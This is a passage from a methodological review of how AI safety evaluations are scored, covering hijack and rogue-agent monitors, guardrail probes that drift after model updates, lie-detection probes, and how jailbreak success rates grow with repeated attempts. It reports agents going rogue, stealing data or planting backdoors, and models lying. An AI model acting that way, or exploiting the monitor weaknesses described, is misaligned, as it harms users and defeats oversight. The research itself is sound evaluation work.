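AUROC changes with the kind of negatives, though not with prevalence. Adding 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to AgentDojo's benign runs as negatives raised the same detector's AUROC from 0.473 to 0.626. The detector happened to score unsuccessful attacks lower than benign runs, so the added negatives were easier to separate from successful attacks.

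The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Nobody had trained it on either benchmark, and it worked much better on AgentDojo than the trained detectors. They ran it with two different language models:

| AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.930 | 0.934 |
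| Compromised runs flagged | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Benign runs flagged | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| Precision at 2% attacks | 9.6% | 32.0% |

The AUROCs are almost the same, but an operator who used the monitor's own decision rule would get over three times the precision with Claude as with Llama. This advantage is uncertain, because Claude's 3.8% false positive rate is based on only about 15 flagged runs out of 392 benign ones, and the 95% interval for its 32% precision is 20% to 59%. The advantage also did not carry over to AgentDrift, where the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions. Its precision there, at a 2% attack rate, was 5.4%, compared with 7.3% for the Llama version.

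A lead in AUROC can also disappear when agents get new tools. In one experiment, the researchers hid a growing share of the tool names from the detectors at test time. With all names visible, the sequence network's AUROC was 0.057 higher than that of the regression with tool names. With none visible, it was 0.113 lower, and the network's false-positive rate had risen from 4.5% to 73.7%. The two AUROCs were equal at some point between 78% and 48% of tool calls having a known tool. The network's training data had contained no unknown tools, and randomly hiding some names during training kept its false-positive rate at 7% or below. The detectors in these experiments scored recorded sessions, so recall measures how many hijacks were found later, not how many were prevented.

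### Precision at a stated attack rate

Other benchmark builders have also started to state an attack rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from an agent's innocent-looking early steps that the agent will later act unethically. Its 1,000 synthetic action sequences are ethical and unethical versions of the same tasks. The main metric is F1 on balanced data, but the researchers also calculate precision assuming that 8% of sequences are unethical.

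| Monitor | F1, balanced | Unethical sequences missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in this group, but at 8% prevalence about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Its F1 would fall to about 0.50 while GPT-5.4's would stay at about 0.82, so Gemma would go from leading by 2 points to trailing by 32. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on this benchmark, which gives it perfect precision, but its true false-positive rate is probably a little above zero.

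The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical sequences and had a precision of at least 70%, assuming 8% of sequences are unethical. None of the seven monitors they compared met both criteria. They took the 8% from the share of malicious queries in chatbot logs, which they acknowledge is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, made a similar calculation for coding agents that go rogue, for example by stealing data or installing a backdoor. They built a test corpus of 7,935 sessions, of which 8.1% are rogue. The detectors' recall and false-positive rates, however, come from a separate balanced set of 108 rogue and 108 clean sessions, which the researchers projected to the 8.1% rate:

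| Detector | F1, balanced | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 8.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.95 | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% |
| 847 pattern-matching rules | 0.65 | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% |

The rules' F1 of 0.65 is lower than the 0.67 that flagging every session would score on this balanced set. Their precision of 8.9% is barely above the 8.1% an operator would get by picking sessions at random.

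The judge's 60% precision is based on six false alarms in 108 clean sessions. A Wilson interval for that false-positive rate runs from 2.6% to 11.6%, which gives a precision of about 42% to 77% without accounting for uncertainty in recall. The clean sessions were matched to the rogue ones by task. If ordinary sessions are easier to recognise as harmless, precision in use would be higher.

False alarms can also inflate recall in this benchmark, because a detector gets credit for a rogue session if it raises an alarm at any step. Felicia and colleagues checked how often the first alarm came within three steps after the agent went rogue. Among the rogue sessions each detector caught, this happened in 89% for the judge and 23% for the rules, compared with 24% for alarms at random steps. Most of the rules' apparent successes were false alarms on harmless steps in sessions where the agent later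 went rogue.

### When better accuracy means worse recall

An average over all cases can improve while performance at a strict threshold gets worse. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Reasoning's Razor* when they compared language-model detectors with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The detectors looked for unsafe text or hallucinations, meaning answers that a supplied document does not support.

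Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by up to 11.1% among the fine-tuned models. With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety detector caught 76.9% of unsafe texts, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. If 2% of texts were unsafe, its precision at that false-positive rate would be about 22% with reasoning and 45% without.

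The researchers traced the drop to overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the probability the model gave to "unsafe". For one harmless text, it rose from 9% to 99%. The average over many false positives also rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Many errors therefore get scores as extreme as those of correct answers, and no strict threshold can separate them.

One exception was CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, where reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6% because it made few false-positive errors there to begin with. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2%. On the other hallucination datasets, averaging also roughly matched or beat the better of the two modes.

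Recall also depends on how the detector expresses confidence. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, average recall on the safety datasets at a 1% false positive rate was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. When the probability of the verdict token was used instead, recall was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. The stated numbers probably take too few distinct values for an operator to set a fine threshold, and recall was zero on several datasets.

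*PreAct-Bench* seems to show the opposite for precision. Switching from the instruct to the thinking version of Qwen3-8B raised precision at 8% from 44.5% to 82.8%, but the share of unethical sequences missed also rose, from 31.8% to 44.5%. Because those monitors gave yes-or-no verdicts, reasoning may only have made the model flag fewer sequences. A comparison at the same false-positive rate, like that of Chegini and colleagues, is needed to determine whether the model became better at detection.

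### A threshold that no longer fits

Even a detector with a well-chosen threshold can behave differently after developers update the underlying model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They trained each probe to recognise harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated version of the model.

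The largest rise in false alarms came when they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions:

| | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 15.1% | about 1% |
| Recall | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |

If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but more benign prompts cross the threshold. Somebody who looked only at recall would report that the update had doubled it, although recall at the original false-positive rate had fallen slightly. If 2% of prompts are harmful, precision at the old threshold would drop from about 44% to 10%.

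Shire and Kim made 18 such comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one, although AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. In that one comparison, recall also halved, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. An existing AUROC-based test for outdated probes flagged none of the 18. With a threshold set for 5% false positives, the false-positive rate doubled in five comparisons and halved in one.

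These counts don't show how often updates cause trouble in general. Eight of the ten large increases were among the first nine comparisons, which the researchers chose without a fixed rule. Most of those nine replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The researchers selected the other nine by a rule set in advance, and three of those moved by a factor of two or more. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters. Running stored benign prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to its target without new labels.

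### The case for AUROC and balanced test sets

Some research questions are better studied without choosing a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) studies whether a model's activations carry information about whether it is lying. It uses AUROC as its main metric because AUROC measures how well a probe separates lies from honest answers without depending on a threshold, and it leaves strict limits on false positives to later work.

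Their results support the choice. On one dataset, where a model gives wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful, a probe trained on other lies had a recall of 76% at the default threshold but an AUROC of 0.31, which means it tended to give honest answers higher scores than lies. On another dataset, where models deny having dangerous knowledge, recall was 0% and AUROC was 0.13. An AUROC that far below 0.5 shows that the probe had picked up a real signal with the wrong sign, whereas the recall alone might suggest that the activations contain nothing useful.

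These findings are about what a model represents internally. They would be weak evidence that the probe is ready to monitor a deployed model, and Moustafa and colleagues don't claim that it is.

A practical reason for using balanced test sets is that examples of misbehaviour are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negatives. For their best probes, AUROC was 0.045 higher on spam detection and 0.055 higher on dishonesty than when they trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. They tested on balanced sets so that the imbalance in training would not skew the results, and reported AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

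Neither metric depends on prevalence, so balancing the test set doesn't inflate the gains. But it discards negatives that would have been easy to keep, and recall at a 1% false positive rate is unreliable with few negatives. If negatives are plentiful, it would be better to test on all of them.

Reweighting lets researchers use every attack they have. A test set with 2% attacks and the 825 harmless sessions from AgentDrift could include only 17 attacks. To use all 831 attacks at that rate, Abbasi and colleagues would have needed about 40,700 harmless sessions. An earlier version of their study discarded attacks to reach the target rate, and its confidence interval at 2% was about two and a half times as wide. A balanced test set is therefore a sound basis for estimating recall and the false-positive rate, but it is a mistake to report its precision or F1 as if half of all real sessions were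 attacks.

### The unknown attack rate

Nobody knows the true attack rate for deployed agents. Abbasi and colleagues set the bottom of their 1% to 10% range by the size of their test pools, *PreAct-Bench* borrows its 8% from chatbot users, and Felicia and colleagues chose the 8.1% when they built their corpus. Applying the Bayes formula to the published recall and false-positive rates shows how much depends on this choice:

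| Detector | Precision at 8% | At 2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with tool names, AgentDrift | 26% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo | 67% | 32% | 2.3% |
| Language-model judge, *StepShield* | 60% | 26% | 1.7% |

The rows come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The gap between the judge's 60% and the regression's 7.6% overstates the difference between them, because the judge's figure assumes four times as many attacks. If one session in a thousand is an attack, at least 97% of the alarms from each of the three detectors would be false.

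The attack rate is hard to estimate from the number of alarms. The regression would raise about 193 alarms per 1,000 sessions if 0.1% were attacks and about 198 if 1% were, and a small change in ordinary traffic could easily produce the same difference.

Real incidents are also hard to collect. Felicia and colleagues had seen agents go rogue in production, but such events were too rare to analyze statistically and the logs were confidential, so they had language models write sessions based on 127 incident patterns. AgentDrift and *PreAct-Bench* are synthetic too. The text classifier scored 0.999 on one and 0.520 on the other, which shows that results on synthetic data can be badly misleading. Operators can measure the false-positive rate on their own traffic, where nearly all sessions are presumably harmless. Recall is harder to measure because that requires real attacks found by other means.

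## Experiments on how attack success is counted

A detector's results depend on its threshold and on the share of attacks in the test. Jailbreak results similarly depend on how many attempts each harmful request gets and how many of those attempts must succeed for the attack to count as successful. The company with the safety filter could report a gain from 0 to 30 points by changing only the rule for combining four attempts. Some published attacks make hundreds or thousands of attempts.

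### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>

Best-of-*k* ASR is the mean of this quantity over the *n* requests in the benchmark:

best-of-*k* ASR = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup>

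One-shot ASR is the mean of the *p*<sub>i</sub>, and it says little about what happens after many attempts. Here are three models with the same one-shot ASR of 2%:

| Model | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| One request in ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
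| One request in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> flattens as *p* rises, so for a given one-shot ASR, best-of-*k* ASR is highest when all requests are equally likely to succeed and lowest when each request either always or never succeeds.

The number of attempts also changes how good a defence looks. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of success on every request from 2% to 0.2%. One-shot ASR falls by 90% and best-of-100 ASR falls from 87% to 18%, but best-of-1,000 ASR falls only from 100% to 86%. All three results describe the same filter, which forces an attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

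In real data, success rates rise more slowly than they would if all requests were alike. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. On any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*. For most models, however, the average of this chance over all requests shrank only as a power of *k*, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this average falls like *k*<sup>−b</sup> for large *k* if the density of *p*, the chance of success per attempt, behaves like *p*<sup>b−1</sup> near zero, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request to it succeeded within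 the allowed number of attempts. It had no such group of very hard requests, and its ASR rose faster than a power law.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running thousands of attempts per request is expensive, so it would be useful to predict the result from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> over this distribution gives an exact formula for the share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts:

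1 − best-of-*k* ASR = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + *k*) / Γ(α + β + *k*)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *k*, the second bracket is close to *k*<sup>−α</sup>, so α controls how fast the number of remaining requests falls.

The evaluator first makes *n* attempts at every request and counts the successes. The next step is to find the α and β that make those counts most likely, allowing for the luck in each count. The evaluator then extrapolates from the best-of-*n* ASR already measured:

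predicted best-of-*k* ASR = 1 − (1 − best-of-*n* ASR) × (*n*/*k*)<sup>α</sup>

For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distribution has α = 0.37 and implies a best-of-100 ASR of about 77%, which leaves 23% of requests unbroken. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by 0.1<sup>0.37</sup>, or 0.43, which reduces it to 10%. The predicted best-of-1,000 ASR is therefore about 90%, and the measured rate was 92.6%. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, predicted only 77% because it assigns zero probability of success to any request with no successes in 100 attempts.

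Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, comparing its predictions with results from 10,000 real attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. SABER predicted best-of-1,000 ASR from 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simpler method. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, by up to 6 points, so an evaluator who wants a safe upper estimate should add a margin.

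The two fitted parameters also explain why attacks change places. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a fitted one-shot ASR of about 27% and another had about 15%. The second had overtaken the first by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it led by 92.6% to 75.2%. Its α was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the first. (At one point the paper describes a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk, but its own formula and data imply the opposite.)

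The Beta assumption passed the researchers' statistical checks in nine of the 12 cases. A more basic problem is that a Beta distribution has no requests with *p* exactly zero, so it predicts that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share of requests is unbreakable and ASR levels off below 100%, but a limited test can't establish how large that share is. A request that has resisted 100 attempts could be unbreakable, or it could have a success probability of up to about 3%, in which case 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break it. SABER handles this uncertainty by assuming the shape of the curve. That worked for a tenfold extrapolation, but a prediction for a million attempts would deserve much less trust.

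### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues looked for published comparisons between methods that were given different numbers of attempts. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established method, GCG. They generated one response per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge marked that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that ASR is only modestly lower when the scorer picks the response than when any success counts, so 0.89 is effectively a best-of-392 rate.

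A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. If all requests were equally likely to succeed, a chance of just under 0.6% per attempt would be enough to produce a success rate of 0.89. The published figures therefore can't show which method works better per attempt, and the new one could be far worse. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too.

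They then reran the experiment on the two Llama 2 chat models, this time collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every sampling setting. On the 13B model, one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but best-of-49 ASR rose steadily as sampling became more random. Most of the increased vulnerability that the original paper attributed to certain settings therefore came from combining random sampling with a rule that counts an attack as successful if any response succeeds. The 7B model is a partial exception because its one-shot ASR also rose noticeably with temperature.

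The best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays the same because the success probabilities of individual requests change. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but it also moved others from practically zero to slightly above. Suppose that before the change, 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so both rates are 20%. After the change, 15% of requests succeed nine times in ten, 65% succeed one time in ten, and the rest never do. One-shot ASR is still 20%, but best-of-49 ASR is about 80%.

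The same effect may explain part of the reputation of elaborate attacks. A comparison by Chu and colleagues used about 50 attempts for each of 17 jailbreak methods but only one for its baseline, the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the comparison's 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with very random sampling. The best-of-50 ASR was 0.83. The strongest of the 17 methods had a reported ASR of 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

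The two figures came from different judges, so the gap of 0.05 means little. The 0.83 is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent. Ten were meant to violate a ban on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of them a clear violation. Still, a new attack scored on the best of 50 attempts ought to beat 50 plain repetitions of the request, and comparing it with a single attempt can't show whether it does.

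### False alarms add up

The arithmetic so far assumes a perfect judge. With an imperfect one, every additional attempt is also another chance for a false alarm. For a single attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for judge error gives the probability *q* of a harmful verdict from the true success probability *p* and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the judge's errors on different attempts are independent, the measured best-of-*k* rate for the request is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>k</sup>. For a model that never gives a harmful response, *q* is just the false-positive rate, and the measured ASR comes entirely from judge errors:

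| Judge's false-positive rate | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |

A judge that correctly labels 99% of harmless responses is usually accurate enough for one-shot attack success rate (ASR), but it could greatly inflate best-of-100 ASR. If its errors were independent, a model that never gave a harmful response would have a measured best-of-100 ASR of about 63%. Real errors are probably less independent. If a judge mislabels every response to certain requests and none of the responses to others, more attempts per request don't add false successes.

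*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides evidence that the problem is serious in practice. The researchers had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, the labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%), though the text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. When the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, a best-of-*N* attack that tried each request up to 10,000 times went from the highest ASR to the lowest in one comparison.

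That correction can lower the ASR too much. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. The true best-of-100 ASR is 18%, but the measured rate is 69%. Only 15% of the flagged responses are real successes, so multiplying by precision gives 11%. This is too low because the first flagged response is often a false alarm on a request for which a later attempt would have succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, which avoids some of this loss but requires more attempts and labelling.

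### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Another way to deal with false alarms is to count a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict *k* times in a row. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chip maker Qualcomm, tried this on 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. The strongest attack's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same.

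When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same response the same verdict, the fall disappeared. The 12 to 24 points therefore measure how consistent the judge is. They don't show that the attacks work only some of the time, although the paper's opening presents the problem that way. To measure that, an evaluator would have to send the model the same prompt several times and judge each response.

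The paper is inconsistent about how judge temperature affects ASR. According to its introduction, a higher temperature inflates ASR by up to 54 points, but according to its results section, raising the temperature to 1 lowered ASR by 15 to 54 points. The decrease is more plausible. In the largest case, ASR under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86% to 32%. A judge that repeated its harmful verdict about nine times in ten would produce roughly that fall, since 0.9<sup>10</sup> is 0.35.

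The size of the test set is also unclear. The results section refers to 10 prompts, but the confidence intervals in the appendix assume 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. The prompts are a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests, so 10 is much more likely. Ten prompts with five seeds give 50 results. Even if all 50 are independent, the confidence interval for an ASR of 80% is about ±11 points, compared with about ±1 point under the appendix's assumption. The general pattern probably holds, because it appeared in all 11 combinations, but the effect sizes are only rough estimates.

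Monteuuis and colleagues see the ten-verdict ASR as correcting an upward bias in the usual ASR. Requiring ten harmful verdicts removes false alarms but makes misses more likely. If a judge correctly labels a harmful response 95% of the time, with independent errors, all ten verdicts will be correct only 60% of the time. A majority vote over ten verdicts would filter out random errors in both directions. A deterministic judge needs even less compute, but it repeats its errors rather than removing them, so an evaluator would need human labels to count them.

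Prompts screened for consistency succeed more often on the stricter test. In the same study, requiring ten successes instead of one before admitting a prompt to the test raised the ten-verdict ASR by 12 to 30 points. Two papers could use the same attack and the same final rule and still differ by 30 points because they had filtered their prompts differently, without describing how.

### Equal budgets

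If success depends on the number of attempts, one remedy is to give every attack the same number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 11 attacks. It counts every response from the target model, including refusals and responses used only for exploration, and stops each attack when the judge finds a success or the response budget runs out. It reports ASR at every budget up to 100 responses, which gives a curve for each attack.

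On Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking of two attack methods depended on how many responses each was allowed. With a budget of five responses, a search method called TAP had an ASR of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for a simple method based on repeated random sampling. At 100 responses, random sampling led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The test used 200 HarmBench requests. Ignoring the pairing of requests, TAP's early lead is about 3.5 standard errors and its later deficit about 1.9, so the early lead is secure and the reversal is likely but less certain.

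The ranking also depended on the target model. On GPT-4o with 100 responses, TAP was far ahead, at 85.0% compared with 54.5%. Averaged over five models, random sampling reached 81.3% and beat all but one of the methods that rely on a second language model. This fits the finding about plain repetition, since much of the apparent advantage of sophisticated methods in earlier comparisons may have come from extra attempts.

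A shared budget limits only the resource it counts. He et al. chose to count responses from the target because every attack needs them, anyone can count them, and providers restrict them through rate limits and account suspensions. But some attacks also rely heavily on a helper model. None of these was efficient in its calls to both the target and the helper, and the one that needed the fewest target responses made many helper calls. The budget also does not account for response length, price, or the human effort behind hand-written templates, and it does not cover multi-turn attacks.

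Giving every attack the same number of attempts doesn't remove judge error. An attack that produces garbled or ambiguous responses may trigger more false alarms per attempt, and because evaluation stops at the first flagged response, one false alarm is enough to count a request as a successful attack.

### The best setting and all the others

Most attacks have settings, such as the choice of template or the length of a conversation, and papers tend to report the one that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should publish the results for all the settings they tried. They tested an attack called PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests, with three templates at each of three conversation lengths, and a second family of attacks with 36 settings:

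| Attack and model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Second family, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Second family, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The 88% covers the three templates at the longest conversation length. Reporting only the best setting would overstate how well the attack typically works and understate how many requests it can succeed on.

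Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" for two of these figures. Some mean the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds, and others mean the ASR of the single best variant. For PAIR on Mistral, the first is 88% and the second is 69%.

According to Maple and colleagues, the strongest objection to their proposal is that the best case is the right thing to report, because it represents what an attacker can do. Their reply, which seems right, is that an attacker can switch templates between attempts, so the best single setting isn't the best case. They also want to keep the best-setting figure and publish the others beside it, which takes little extra work because the researchers have already run those settings.

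Their evidence is weaker on why ASR rises from 69% for the best template to 88% for all three combined. They attribute the rise to templates succeeding on different requests, but using three templates also means making three attempts. The templates had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 93% of requests. They ran each setting once, so their data can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Running the best template three times would show how much each contributes.

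A different weakness of the mean is that it depends on which settings the researchers included. On a third model, Qwen3 0.6B, the second family's best setting reached 52% and the mean was 7.1%. Twenty-four of the 36 settings never succeeded. Without them, the mean would be 21%, and the best setting would look much more typical. The mean is therefore informative only if the reader knows why those settings were included. The combined figure doesn't change when settings that never work are added, but adding ones that occasionally work can only raise it.

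### Any success, typical success or repeatable success

Researchers disagree about which of these rates best represents the risk. For *k* attempts at a request with success probability *p*, there are three candidates for the estimand:

| What counts | Averaged over requests | Every request at 2%, ten attempts | One request in fifty always succeeds, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> | 18% | 2% |
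| Typical success | *p* | 2% | 2% |
| Success every time | *p*<sup>k</sup> | 0% | 2% |

Feng et al. favour counting an attack as successful if any of a large number of attempts succeeds, because attackers can automate their attempts. This makes sense when one success is enough to do the damage, as when someone obtains working instructions for a weapon and can keep them. The usual objection, made by He et al., is that unlimited access is unrealistic because repeated harmful requests can get an account suspended. A small number of attempts may describe most attackers better than 1,000. Counting any success also assumes that the attacker can recognise the one good response among many bad ones. Chouldechova et al. found that a trained scoring model does this nearly as well as the judge, but a novice looking for a correct recipe might do worse.

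Typical success measures how often a single attempt works. Multiplied by the number of harmful requests a service receives, it gives the expected number of harmful responses, provided the benchmark's requests resemble the real ones. It is also practical because it doesn't depend on the choice of *k*. However, an attacker who keeps trying could have an 87% chance of success even when typical success is 2%.

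Monteuuis and colleagues argue for measuring repeatable success, reasoning that a prompt which works every time is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck. That is true of a single prompt, and it matters to an attacker who needs a steady supply of material such as personalised scam messages. As *k* grows, the repeatable success rate approaches the share of requests that succeed every time. But a low rate is poor evidence that a model is safe, because a model that complies with every request one time in fifty would score almost zero.

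An evaluator who records the number of successes on each request doesn't have to choose in advance. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, *c*/*n* estimates typical success. For any *k* up to *n*, the other two have unbiased estimates that consider every way of drawing *k* of the *n* attempts:

any success = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

success every time = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and is zero if *k* is larger than *n*. With one success in ten attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 50%, whereas setting *p* = 0.1 in 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> gives 41%.

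## Experiments that change only the random seed

Sending a model the same request many times shows how much its responses vary. Researchers can also repeat a whole evaluation, or train the model again, changing only the random seed. The results then differ only by chance, so a reported gain about the size of those differences needs more evidence.

The best-known early example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked like those of two different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) compared algorithms for Atari games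 using up to 100 runs of each, and found large discrepancies between conclusions based on average scores alone and conclusions that accounted for the uncertainty from having only a few runs.

### Twenty evaluations of the same model

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine language models 20 times each on mathematics problems. They did not retrain the models, so the seeds changed only the sampled answers. Two of the tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points, respectively.

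The paper reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the range between the best and worst seeds, because accuracy on 30 independent problems has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. No standard deviation for AIME'24 in the paper's results table exceeds 8.9 points.

They then re-tested published models with the same software and hardware, using ten seeds on the small tests. Here are some of the accuracies, with standard deviations across seeds:

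| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3, reinforcement learning | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| LIMR, reinforcement learning | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (baseline) | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
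| OpenThinker, trained on worked solutions | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Open-RS3 beat its starting model by only 1.0 point on AIME'24. DeepScaleR's and OpenThinker's gains held up on both AIME'24 and AIME'25. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25. More seeds on AIME'24 would not have revealed this difference, because they only improve the estimate of performance on the same 30 problems.

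Hochlehnert and colleagues infer too much from a plot of the improved models' scores against the spread of single runs of the 1.5B starting model. They conclude from the overlap that the new models are not significantly better, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's average of 37.0 is within two single-run standard deviations of the starting model's average, yet the gain of 8.3 points is about 3.2 standard errors. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept this gain as robust.

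Experiments that change only the seed also miss some of the variation between laboratories. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, its AIME'24 accuracy differed by up to 8 points, even after they averaged over seeds.

### Five reseeds of one sparse autoencoder

Interpretability researchers have a harder measurement problem, because nobody knows which features a language model really uses. They therefore judge sparse autoencoders by indirect tests, most often those in a suite called SAEBench, and new designs typically claim small improvements on them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether these tests can detect such improvements. The audit covers six tests, which examine an SAE's latents, the individual units that are supposed to correspond to features:

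- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from only a few latents.
- A newer version of sparse probing, called sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5.
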